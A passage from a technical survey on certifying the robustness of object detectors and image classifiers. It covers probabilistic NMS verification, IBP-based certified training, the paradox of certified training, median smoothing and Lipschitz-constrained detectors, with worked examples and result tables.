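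Only that one factor has to hold for new images, so the number of outputs doesn't matter. If more than 1% of perturbed images needed a larger factor, the chance that none of 5,000 random ones would need it would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²².

**Verifying NMS.** The second step treats the region as given and uses no sampling. It looks for a "safe" candidate, one that meets two conditions for every output in the region:

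- it has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box,
- no badly placed box of the same class can suppress it.

A box can suppress the candidate only if its confidence is at least as high as the candidate's and the two overlap by at least 0.45. If a safe candidate exists, NMS always returns a good box, because it keeps either the candidate or a box that suppresses it, and any such box is also good by the second condition.

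Suppose candidate A always has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box, and box B may suppress it. At a threshold of 0.5, A is safe if B's IoU with the true box never falls below 0.55, even though B may replace it, but not if B's IoU can fall to 0.4. Cheng's non-max-inclusion would instead merge the two boxes. The optimisation program Gurobi searches for the worst case, which takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

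The printed pseudocode is less strict than the definition because it checks for possible suppressors only among boxes whose class is uncertain. It skips any badly placed box that certainly has the right class, though such a box could also suppress the candidate. The proof covers these boxes, so a program that follows the definition is sound at this step, but one that follows the pseudocode may not be.

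**Refining the region.** If the second step finds an output that would lose the object, the network may not be able to produce that output. The third step estimates the distance from the found output to the nearest one the network can produce, removes a ball of that radius around the found output from the region, and repeats the NMS check.

The estimate has to be cautious, because with two million outputs even a reachable output may be far from every sample. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the sampled outputs are. Suppose a typical sample is 9 units from the nearest other sample and 10 from the farthest. An output whose nearest and farthest samples are also 9 and 10 units away gets an estimated distance of 0, so nothing is removed. If those distances are 19 and 20 units instead, the estimate is about 0.5.

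The method returns "unsafe" if the suspicious output seems reachable or if the method runs out of refinement rounds. An "unsafe" verdict is therefore closer to IoUCert's "unknown" than to a counterexample.

### What the 98% guarantee covers

With one refinement round and 37,000 samples per object, the guarantee is, with 98% confidence, that the detector keeps the object in at least 98% of randomly perturbed images. The confidence level means that unlucky sampling may produce a false guarantee in at most 2% of runs. The share of images is defined for a chosen distribution of perturbations, normally independent uniform noise on every pixel.

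Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 100 photographs from the COCO dataset with more than 520 labelled objects. The noise was at most one or two grey levels (1/255 or 2/255). Average times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics processors. To check the certificates, they tried a million further random perturbations per object.

| Model and noise | Objects kept in all million trials | Of these, certified | Certified, but lost at least once |
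|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x, 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 4 objects |
| YOLO11x, 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 2 objects |
| YOLOv3-spp, 1/255 | 364 | 95.6% | none |
| YOLOv3-spp, 2/255 | 356 | 87.4% | none |

The numbers in the last column follow from the error rates in the paper. For four objects, at least one image in the perturbation set makes YOLO11x lose the object, so a strict certificate, which must cover every image, would be false. The guarantee that the model detects the object in at least 98% of images may still hold, because a few failures in a million trials are far below 2%.

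This bears on a dispute between the two papers. Brückner and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues' method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". Liu and colleagues themselves say that their kind of method "cannot provide deterministic guarantees" and that they aim at sensor noise rather than attacks. Their certificates are unsound as proofs about every image within ε, so Brückner and colleagues are right to distinguish them from their own certificates. But Liu and colleagues intend theirs as probabilistic statements, which a single counterexample does not refute. For small ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues also describe a refinement step, which they call sound, that uses linear relaxation instead of sampling.

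The distinction matters in practice because random pixel noise, like random feature noise, rarely comes near the worst case. If an output depended equally on all 1,228,800 colour values of a 640 by 640 pixel image, the worst perturbation would move it about 1,900 times as far as typical uniform noise.

The comparison with PGD supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues report the distance between their lower bounds on IoU and the values that PGD reached, and treat a smaller distance as a sign of tighter bounds. For YOLO11x at 2/255, the average distance is 0.50 for their method and 0.62 for a simpler sampling method that generally gives higher bounds. If PGD's values lay above both bounds, the higher bounds would be closer to them, not farther away. If the values lay between the two bounds, the distances could not add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.12. Most likely, PGD often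 pushed the IoU far below the "lower bound", which no attack could do if the bound were a deterministic certificate.

### Several objects and newer architectures

IoUCert's rule that only the top-scoring box counts does not extend directly to images with several objects. A verifier would have to show that each object keeps a good box of its own and that no extra box appears. NMS also makes the result for one object depend on the others. If two cars are close together, the box on one may suppress the box on the other.

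The NMS check by Liu and colleagues already handles part of this problem. It considers one true object at a time and treats a neighbouring car's box as badly placed for the car in question, so the check fails if that box could suppress the right one. But the guarantees weaken when combined across objects. For an image with five certified objects, adding up the permitted failures leaves a guarantee, with 90% confidence, that 90% of perturbed images keep all five.

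A guarantee that objects do not disappear does not rule out false boxes. Liu and colleagues adapt the second step to exclude them, but tested this on only ten images. The second step accepts any region that contains the outputs, so the region could come from IBP or CROWN instead of from samples. This would give a deterministic certificate that includes NMS if the bounds were tight enough, but for a full-size YOLO they currently are not.

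Brückner and colleagues describe attention layers and anchor-free heads as highly challenging for current verifiers, but removing the anchors doesn't necessarily make the overlap calculation harder. If a head predicts the distances from a point to the box's four edges, each edge depends on one output, and the corner-based method applies directly. But some newer heads compute each distance as a weighted average whose weights also depend on the image.

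Attention causes the same difficulty throughout the network because it multiplies features by weights computed from the same image. This is another case of the dependency problem. If both factors equal the same x in [−1, 1], their product lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs, so Liu and colleagues could include YOLO11, which has attention layers and no anchors.

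## Training detectors on bounds that start at the input

Whole-detector verifiers such as IoUCert bound networks that are already trained, usually without regard to their bounds. Plain IBP certified no boxes on Cohen and colleagues' ordinarily trained runway and digit networks. Certified training adjusts the weights to narrow the bounds. Feature-level training does this only for the last layers, but a guarantee about pixels requires training that also keeps the intervals narrow through the whole backbone. Most experience with such training comes from image classifiers.

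### IBP training step by step

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can adapt to the loose bounds of IBP until they become tight. For a classifier, each training step works as follows:

1. Replace every pixel value xᵢ with the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] and carry the intervals through all the layers.
2. Form the worst-case output, which combines the lower bound on the right class's score with the upper bounds on all the other scores.
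3. Compute the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, for the clean output and again for the worst-case output.
4. Add the two losses with weights w and 1 − w, and update the network by gradient descent.

During training, ε grows from 0 to its final value, while w falls from 1 towards 0.

Suppose three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first class is correct, and IBP bounds the change in each score by 0.8. The worst-case output is then (2.2, 1.8, 1.3). The correct class still scores highest, so the image is certified. Cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ exp(other score − correct score)), which gives 0.20 for the clean output and 0.73 for the worst-case one. With w = 0.5, the training loss is 0.46.

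Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's score increases and rises as any other score increases, so no image in the perturbation set can have a higher loss than the worst-case output, even if no image produces that output. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the scores further apart or by narrowing their intervals. Each affine layer multiplies the interval radii by its absolute weights, so gradient descent shrinks weights that widen the intervals without improving the prediction.

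*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that training methods based on linear relaxations consistently do worse than IBP, even though their bounds are tighter. It cites the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Why training is unstable at first

A standard random initialisation for ReLU networks gives the weights a variance of 2/576 in a convolution where each output sums 576 inputs (3 by 3 positions across 64 channels). The absolute values of the weights for each output then add up to about 27, so the convolution multiplies an interval's radius by about 27. A ReLU halves the radius of an interval centred on zero, so each layer multiplies the radius by about 13.5. Six such layers turn a pixel radius of 8/255 into about 190,000.

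The worst-case loss is then very large. A ten-class network that ignores the image and gives every class the same score has a loss of only log 10, or about 2.3. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until the output hardly depends on the image, and training may never recover.

Raising ε slowly avoids this. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the usual schedule. Training starts with a few warm-up epochs on the clean loss alone. In the ramp-up that follows, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the epochs and linearly after that. Gowal's original method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs.

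In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by drawing the initial weights from a much narrower distribution, so that the interval radius stays roughly constant from layer to layer. In the example, the weights would have to be 13.5 times smaller. Batch normalisation complicates this, because dividing by the standard deviation of a layer's outputs cancels any change in the scale of its weights. CNN7, the seven-layer network that most of these studies use, has batch normalisation before every ReLU, so the extra penalty that Shi and colleagues add to stabilise early training presumably helps more there than the initialisation does. They use batch normalisation to reduce an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

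On an untrained network, CROWN-IBP gives tighter bounds than IBP because it uses a single back-substitution from the output, so the loss is less extreme. During the ramp-up, training shifts from these bounds to plain IBP bounds, which can become the tighter of the two once the network has adapted to them. Kaulen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the best final mixture keeps some CROWN-IBP at a radius of 2/255 but is almost pure IBP at 8/255.

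### Propagating a smaller box, or blending in an attack

Even after a careful ramp-up, IBP overestimates the worst case and constrains the network more than necessary. SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, propagates only part of the perturbation set. It runs PGD to find a damaging image, then places a small box of radius λε around that image, with λ between 0 and 1. If the small box would extend outside the full one, SABR moves it back inside.

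For a pixel with a clean value of 0.5, an ε of 0.1 allows values from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose PGD pushes the pixel to 0.6 and λ is 0.2. The small box has a radius of 0.02, so SABR centres it on 0.58 and propagates [0.56, 0.60]. This interval is a fifth as wide as [0.4, 0.6] and lies in a region where the loss is probably high.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box and mixes its loss with that of an attack:

loss = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on the PGD image).

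If the IBP loss is 5, the attack loss is 0.5 and α is 0.02, the combined loss is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.59. TAPS also combines IBP with an attack, but it applies the attack to the features at an inner layer.

The loss that SABR and MTL-IBP compute is not a guaranteed upper bound, so some image in the set may have a higher loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove robustness, and a separate verifier is needed to certify it.

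Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a penalty on the difference between the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean image. CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, transfers the teacher's features instead. The same paper also adds distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP.

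The IBP term makes these networks certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher classified 72.4% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. It certified 65.1% of the images for the network trained with the IBP term. These networks need very little IBP to be certifiable. In AD-CERT's tests on Tiny ImageNet, with α between 0.0005 and 0.05, lowering α raised clean accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α was too low.

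### Results for image classifiers

The following results are for classifiers, not detectors. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images. Each entry gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
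| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |

The first four rows of the table come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched automatically for good training settings. They list two settings per method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The last two rows come from the AD-CERT paper.

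Small differences in this table mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds half a percentage point, the largest standard deviation they saw between training runs. AD-CERT's lead on CIFAR-10 is about that size. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT had the best certified accuracy among the results compared in its paper, but the retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points better.

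The results in the first four rows are also too optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The newer losses clearly help at small radii, but at 8/255 none improves on well-tuned IBP by more than about half a percentage point of certified accuracy. SortNet, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% clean accuracy at that radius. So for large perturbations, the architecture has mattered more than the choice of IBP-based loss.

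SABR and MTL-IBP may help detectors less than they help classifiers, because their certified accuracy depends on a powerful verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them using CROWN without branch-and-bound. Plain IBP training gave the highest certified accuracy, 53.2%, compared with 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. The published figures for MTL-IBP and SABR, 63.2% and 62.8%, required branch-and-bound. Branch-and-bound is much harder to run on a detector under pixel noise, so plain IBP could be a better starting point for detectors.

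### From classes to a steering angle

A box coordinate is a number, so the closest evidence comes from regression. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a steering angle from a 66 by 200 pixel camera image. The perturbation rotated the image by up to 2° in either direction.

Each pixel in a rotated image is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, with weights that depend on the angle. Interval arithmetic over a range of angles therefore gives an interval for every pixel. The intervals for the full range of angles would be too wide, so each training step uses only a small range around a random angle. After training, the verifier covers the full range by input splitting.

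For a label y and output bounds L and U, the worst-case part of the loss is the average squared error of the two bounds. If c is the midpoint of the bounds and r is half their width, this equals

½((L − y)² + (U − y)²) = (c − y)² + r².

The loss therefore always falls when the interval moves towards the label or narrows. Cheng's robust loss squares the average of the two errors, so when the bounds lie outside the tolerance interval on both sides, only narrowing lowers it. With a label of 0, no tolerance and bounds of [−2, 6], the formula above gives 20 and Cheng's gives 16. Centring the interval on the label would lower the first value to 16 but leave Cheng's unchanged. The drawback of the squared-error version is that it has no tolerance, so it reaches zero only if both bounds equal the label.

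Yang, Laurel and colleagues compared three ways of training the steering network. The certified error is the distance from the label to the farther of the two bounds, averaged over the test images.

| Training | Mean error | Certified error | Width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error with rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Interval loss | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

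Without the interval loss, the bounds covered nearly every steering angle from −90° to 90°. Adding the loss narrowed them to an average width of 5.43°. The certified error is 2.69° higher than the ordinary error, almost exactly half that width, so most of the remaining error is present even without perturbation.

The interval loss also lowered the ordinary error compared with the first row. The group attributes this to less overfitting. That would also explain why dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off neurons, lowered the error even more. The group did not combine dropout with the interval loss.

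This shows that bounds can start at the pixels and still be useful for a driving network. But a network with one output, under a perturbation with one parameter, is a much easier case than a detector under pixel noise.

Rotating an image also moves its box labels. At 100 pixels from the image centre, a 2° rotation shifts an object by 3.5 pixels. Training on small ranges of angles would help, because the label could follow the chosen angle. Within 0.1° either side of that angle, the object would move by less than 0.2 pixels. But near the border of a grid cell, even a small movement can change which cell should detect the object.

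### A worst-case loss for a detector

A detector needs a worst-case version of each part of its loss. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the bounds on the raw confidence of candidate box i, before the sigmoid. The confidence loss is

log(1 + exp(−lᵢ)) if the candidate should detect an object, and

log(1 + exp(uᵢ)) if it should not.

These are the ordinary cross-entropy terms, evaluated at the less favourable bound. For a candidate on an object with a raw confidence of 0.8 and bounds of [−0.4, 2], using the lower bound raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.91. The classification loss for candidates on objects is computed from the same worst-case output as in IBP training.

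The box loss also applies only to candidates on an object. It can penalise each box value whose bounds leave the tolerance around its label, as in feature-level training, or it can bound the overlap with the true box g and use

1 − (lower bound on IoU with g).

Empty candidates can dominate the training loss. In the small competition YOLO, an image with one object might have one candidate that should detect it and 844 that should not. Suppose the raw confidence of an empty candidate is −5 and can move by 5. In the worst case, its loss rises from 0.007 to 0.69, so 844 such candidates contribute 585 in total. An object candidate at +5 with the same uncertainty contributes only 0.69. The network can therefore remove nearly all of the loss by lowering every score until it detects nothing. Averaging the loss separately over the two groups would make this much less effective.

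For images with a single object, the confidence loss is also stricter than IoUCert's certificate. IoUCert accepts a badly placed box with a high score as long as another box is certain to score higher. A loss could match this by treating candidate boxes like the classes of a classifier and comparing the lower bound on a well-placed box's score with the upper bounds on the badly placed boxes' scores. This loss would still need a separate term to keep the winning score above the threshold, and it would not prevent false boxes in images with several objects.

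### Where the gradient vanishes

A loss based on the IoU bound can have zero gradient, which leaves training without a direction. For example, suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the prediction is correct, but each of its four coordinates can move by up to r pixels. When r is below 5, the smallest possible box gives the lowest IoU, which is (10 − 2r)²/100. When r is 5 or more, the intervals for opposite edges meet or overlap, so the bound stays at 0.

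The table compares the resulting loss with a squared tolerance loss for one coordinate, with δ = 1. The slopes show how fast each loss falls as r shrinks.

| r | IoU lower bound | Slope of the IoU loss | Slope of the tolerance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The IoU loss gives the least guidance when the bounds are widest. On an untrained network, r would be far above 5 for every object, and this loss would have no gradient. The tolerance loss gives the most guidance when the bounds are widest, so training could begin with it and add the IoU loss once the lower bounds on IoU are above zero. The IoU loss would then be useful because it accounts for object size.

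Brückner and colleagues cite a result that the partial derivatives of IoU are never zero in the region they search. This can hold only where the boxes overlap, since the IoU of separate boxes stays at 0 when they move slightly. Zero derivatives don't affect verification, which requires only the minimum IoU, but training also requires the gradient.

Sigmoids cause a similar problem. If the lower bound on a raw confidence is −10, the score is about 0.00005 and barely changes when the bound moves, so a loss that measures how far the score is below a threshold has almost no gradient. Cross-entropy computed from the raw bound still has a gradient of magnitude nearly 1.

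YOLOv3's box formulas also contain sigmoids, so a tolerance loss measured in pixels can stop decreasing while the bounds are still far too wide. YOLOv2's exponential causes the opposite problem: an upper bound of 10 on the width offset gives a box 22,000 times as wide as its anchor. Measuring the tolerance on the offsets themselves avoids both problems. Brückner and colleagues prove that different offsets always give different boxes, so a true box within the formula's range has exactly one set of target offsets.

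### How close published detectors come

Most detectors in current verification tests were trained in other ways. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the small competition YOLO was trained adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training provides no bounds, but the penalty probably narrows the bounds that IBP computes, because IBP multiplies interval radii by those absolute values. Kaulen and colleagues also include an ℓ1 penalty in their certified training.

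Brückner and colleagues trained their SSD with its ordinary loss. This was enough to prove robustness to brightness and contrast changes in many cases, but certified training would matter more for pixel noise.

*Towards Certified Object Detectors*, which Nirala and Sarkar presented at an image processing conference in 2025, may be the published work closest to a certified YOLO. Brückner and colleagues describe its method as IBP without branching, tested on toy models, and say it does not support anchors or heads on several grids. They do not say how Nirala and Sarkar trained the models. If IBP alone certified a useful share of the boxes, the training probably took the bounds into account.

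Cohen and colleagues named certified training for object detection as future work in 2024. Their runway network would be a convenient first test. It outputs only four coordinates, so the loss from the steering experiment applies without changes. Researchers could then use the exact IoU bound to measure how many boxes IBP certifies after training.

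## Certified bounds against measured robustness

Networks trained for provable bounds are usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs than other networks. No certified classifier in the CIFAR-10 table above exceeded about 55% clean accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Mao and colleagues adversarially trained a smaller network at the same radius, and it reached 69.3%. That network has no certificate, so part of the gap may reflect greater real robustness in the certified networks. The rest comes from training networks to have bounds that are easy to compute.

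### Why IBP training costs clean accuracy

Mao and colleagues measure the looseness of IBP by propagation tightness, the ratio introduced earlier:

τ = radius of the smallest correct interval / radius of the IBP interval.

IBP is exact when τ is 1, and its interval is 100 times as wide as the exact one when τ is 0.01. Suppose an output is y = 3h₁ − 2h₂, and both hidden neurons equal the input x. Then y equals x, so changing x by up to ε changes y by at most ε, but IBP gives a bound of 5ε, so τ is 0.2. A network that computes y = h₁ makes the same predictions with a τ of 1. IBP training penalises the wider interval, so gradient descent shrinks weights whose effects cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that for linear networks, under some conditions on the gradients, following the gradient of the extra loss from the intervals never lowers τ.

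Removing the cancellation does not limit what the network can compute in this example, but it does when several outputs share the same neurons. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the contributions through all hidden neurons have the same sign. If no weight is zero, then for any two inputs and any two outputs, the signs of three of the four weights in the two layers' combined matrix determine the sign of the fourth. A d by d matrix then has only 2d − 1 independent signs out of d², or 19 of 100 for d = 10.

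If one output adds two neighbouring pixels to measure brightness and another subtracts them to find an edge, the four weights have signs +, +, + and −, which the rule excludes. Setting weights to zero avoids this restriction, for example by giving each pixel its own hidden neuron, but it requires wide layers. The need for width may help explain why widening a seven-layer network steadily raised its certified accuracy on the training images, while adding layers beyond seven lowered it.

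Mao and colleagues measure τ in ReLU networks for very small perturbations around each image. They compare training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with accuracies given in per cent.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean / certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| Attack plus weak IBP penalty | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
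| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy fell as tightness rose. At 2/255, most of that loss was unnecessary, because the weak penalty gave the best certified accuracy with a tightness τ of only 0.033. A precise verifier can make up for loose intervals at that radius. At 8/255, the verifier needed tighter intervals, and the tighter networks had higher certified accuracy.

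Comparing methods by a single pair of clean and certified accuracy scores can mislead, because every method has settings that trade one for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare all the best trade-offs each method can reach. SABR generally does better where clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP does better where certified accuracy is high.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

No training method can remove the looseness of IBP entirely. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled negative, and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be right for every perturbation radius below 1. But IBP cannot prove the correct signs around all three points at every such radius for any feedforward ReLU network, whatever its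 size or shape.

A network that computes

f(y) = 1 − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = 1 − |y|

has the correct sign at every such radius. Around 0, both ReLUs range over [0, ε], so IBP bounds f by [1 − 2ε, 1], although the true range is [1 − ε, 1]. The proof therefore fails once ε reaches 0.5. A steeper network does better:

g(y) = 1 − 10·ReLU(y − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−y − 0.9).

For inputs within ε of 0, both of the network's ReLUs output zero until ε exceeds 0.9, and IBP proves the correct sign for ε up to 0.95. IBP can prove it at radii closer to 1 for even steeper networks, but for none of them at every radius below 1.

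A network with the correct sign at every radius below 1 must cross zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has the same value at two points, IBP's output for some interval strictly between them contains that value. Here the value is 0 and the interval fits inside a radius below 1, so IBP cannot prove that the sign is correct at that radius.

The radius at which IBP fails depends on the network. If the radius is fixed in advance, a suitable network may exist, such as g at radius 0.9. Mirman and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. They present their own three-point theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy of about 60% and standard accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10. But the three-point theorem does not limit benchmark scores, because benchmarks fix the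 radius in advance.

Their result for networks with one hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. It concerns the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels of −1 and 1, and a radius α of at most 1. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, then for any ReLU network with one hidden layer that outputs the exact labels at the points, IBP cannot prove that the output keeps the correct sign within α of every point. For α = 0.1, 25 points are enough, whatever the width of the layer. Once a ReLU has switched on, it stays on for all points further in the same direction, so the imprecision of the IBP bounds accumulates. If no IBP proof is required, one hidden layer can classify any finite set of points on a line correctly at every radius below half the smallest separation.

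These theorems do not cover activations that both fall and rise. A neuron that computes |y| directly would give the exact range in the first example, but preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues suggest that such activations do not make networks easier to train or certify.

### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds often makes results worse. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds should help if loose ones cause the loss of accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same classifier of handwritten digits with different bounds, at a noise radius of 0.3. They measured the precision of each bounding method on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. This measure differs from τ.

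| Bounds used in training | Precision | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Tighter bounds certify every image that looser bounds certify on the same network, so with a perfect optimiser a strictly tighter method would do at least as well. Symbolic intervals are strictly tighter than IBP but scored three points lower, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

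Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. CROWN chooses a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower line of an unstable ReLU, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate this with the one-neuron network

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1].

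When w is 0.01, CROWN's lower bound on y is 0.01. When w is −0.01, the bound is 1, which is exact. If training starts at w = 0.01 and follows the gradient to raise the bound, w increases and has to reach 1 before the bound does, although decreasing w by 0.02 would have given the same bound. IBP's lower bound is 1 for every w up to 1, with no jump.

The other property is sensitivity. Symbolic methods use lines that depend on the weights of earlier layers, and back-substitution multiplies them together. The loss can then respond to small weight changes in a strongly nonlinear way, which can create poor local minima. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter methods, but improving one property often worsened another.

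Balauca and colleagues instead smooth the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights. They prove that this removes jumps in the loss and makes its local minima less sharp. One version, PGPE, evaluates the loss for 256 randomly changed copies of the network and needs no gradient. Another, RGS, averages the gradients of two changed copies and is up to 40 times faster.

On a three-layer digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, IBP reached higher certified accuracy than CROWN under ordinary training (91.2% against 90.0%), but CROWN did better with PGPE smoothing (91.5% against 87.0%). At larger radii, ordinary IBP training remained best. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, it reached 25.7% certified accuracy, compared with 22.2% for CROWN with smoothing.

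CROWN can outperform IBP even without smoothing. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary CROWN training certified 53.2%, compared with 45.4% for IBP. Smoothing with RGS raised CROWN's result to 54.9%, so most of its advantage over IBP did not depend on smoothing. Balauca and colleagues checked every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier, whereas the earlier study by Jovanović and colleagues used the bounds from training.

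IBP-based methods still have an advantage because they require less computation than CROWN. MTL-IBP certified 63.2% at 2/255 with a larger, seven-layer network, on which CROWN training was too computationally demanding to run. Computation would be an even greater obstacle for a detector, which has thousands of outputs. Balauca and colleagues also leave open whether discontinuity and sensitivity fully explain the paradox.

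### Median smoothing

A detector can also have a robustness guarantee without bounds on its layers. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) runs an existing detector on 2,000 noisy copies of an image and reports the median of each box coordinate. The guarantee applies to this combined detector, not the original one.

To take medians across runs, the method needs lists of the same length with matching entries, but a detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order. If noise makes one box vanish, all later boxes move up a place, and the medians mix different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore assign every box to a bin according to its class and its position on a 3 by 3 grid. They sort the boxes in each bin by location and fill empty places with infinity. A dog detected in only some noisy copies of the image then does not shift the boxes for cars. Each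 place holds four coordinates and a class number, so detection becomes a regression problem. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) runs before the medians are taken, so the guarantee covers it.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and let the attacker's perturbation have a Euclidean length below ε. The median for the perturbed image then lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the unperturbed one:

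Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of a car falls between 100 and 104 pixels in the middle 90% of noisy copies, no such perturbation can move the median out of that range. Because 2,000 copies only estimate the percentiles, the method uses slightly more extreme values, which gives each bound 99.999% confidence.

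A mean would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme outputs can shift it far. If a coordinate can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 and its mean is 320, the corresponding bounds are 48 and 592, even if the box hardly moves in practice.

Chiang and colleagues took the lowest IoU among the 16 boxes formed by combining the upper and lower bounds of the four coordinates, as Cohen and colleagues later did. On the 5,000 COCO test images, YOLOv3 had an average precision at an IoU of 0.5 (AP50) of 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to 32.0%, and the certified AP50 was 4.2%. Without a denoiser in front of the detector, the clean and certified scores were 9.5% and 0.4%. Before smoothing, Faster R-CNN had a higher AP50 than YOLOv3, but its certified AP50 was only 1.5%.

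The radius of 0.36 is a Euclidean length. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.0008, or a fifth of a grey level.

An attack within this radius lowered the smoothed detector's recall, the share of objects it finds, by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certified score is probably far below the true worst case. But the attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so it may have missed damaging perturbations.

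### LipSSD

LipSSD limits how much most of its layers can amplify a change. If no layer in a chain can increase the Euclidean length of a change, the whole chain cannot either. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretch factor would be enough to ensure this, but the smaller factors would weaken the gradients during training. Lébé and colleagues instead push all the factors towards 1 by repeating the update

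M ← 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM.

A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. They also replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero, and replace most max-pooling with the Euclidean length of each window. The class head has the same constraint, but the box head does not, because they consider it an open question how well such networks can do regression.

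Lébé and colleagues compute no certificate and state that their detector is not certified. The constrained layers might support a guarantee on class scores, but nothing limits the box coordinates, and the detector still applies the usual threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) afterwards.

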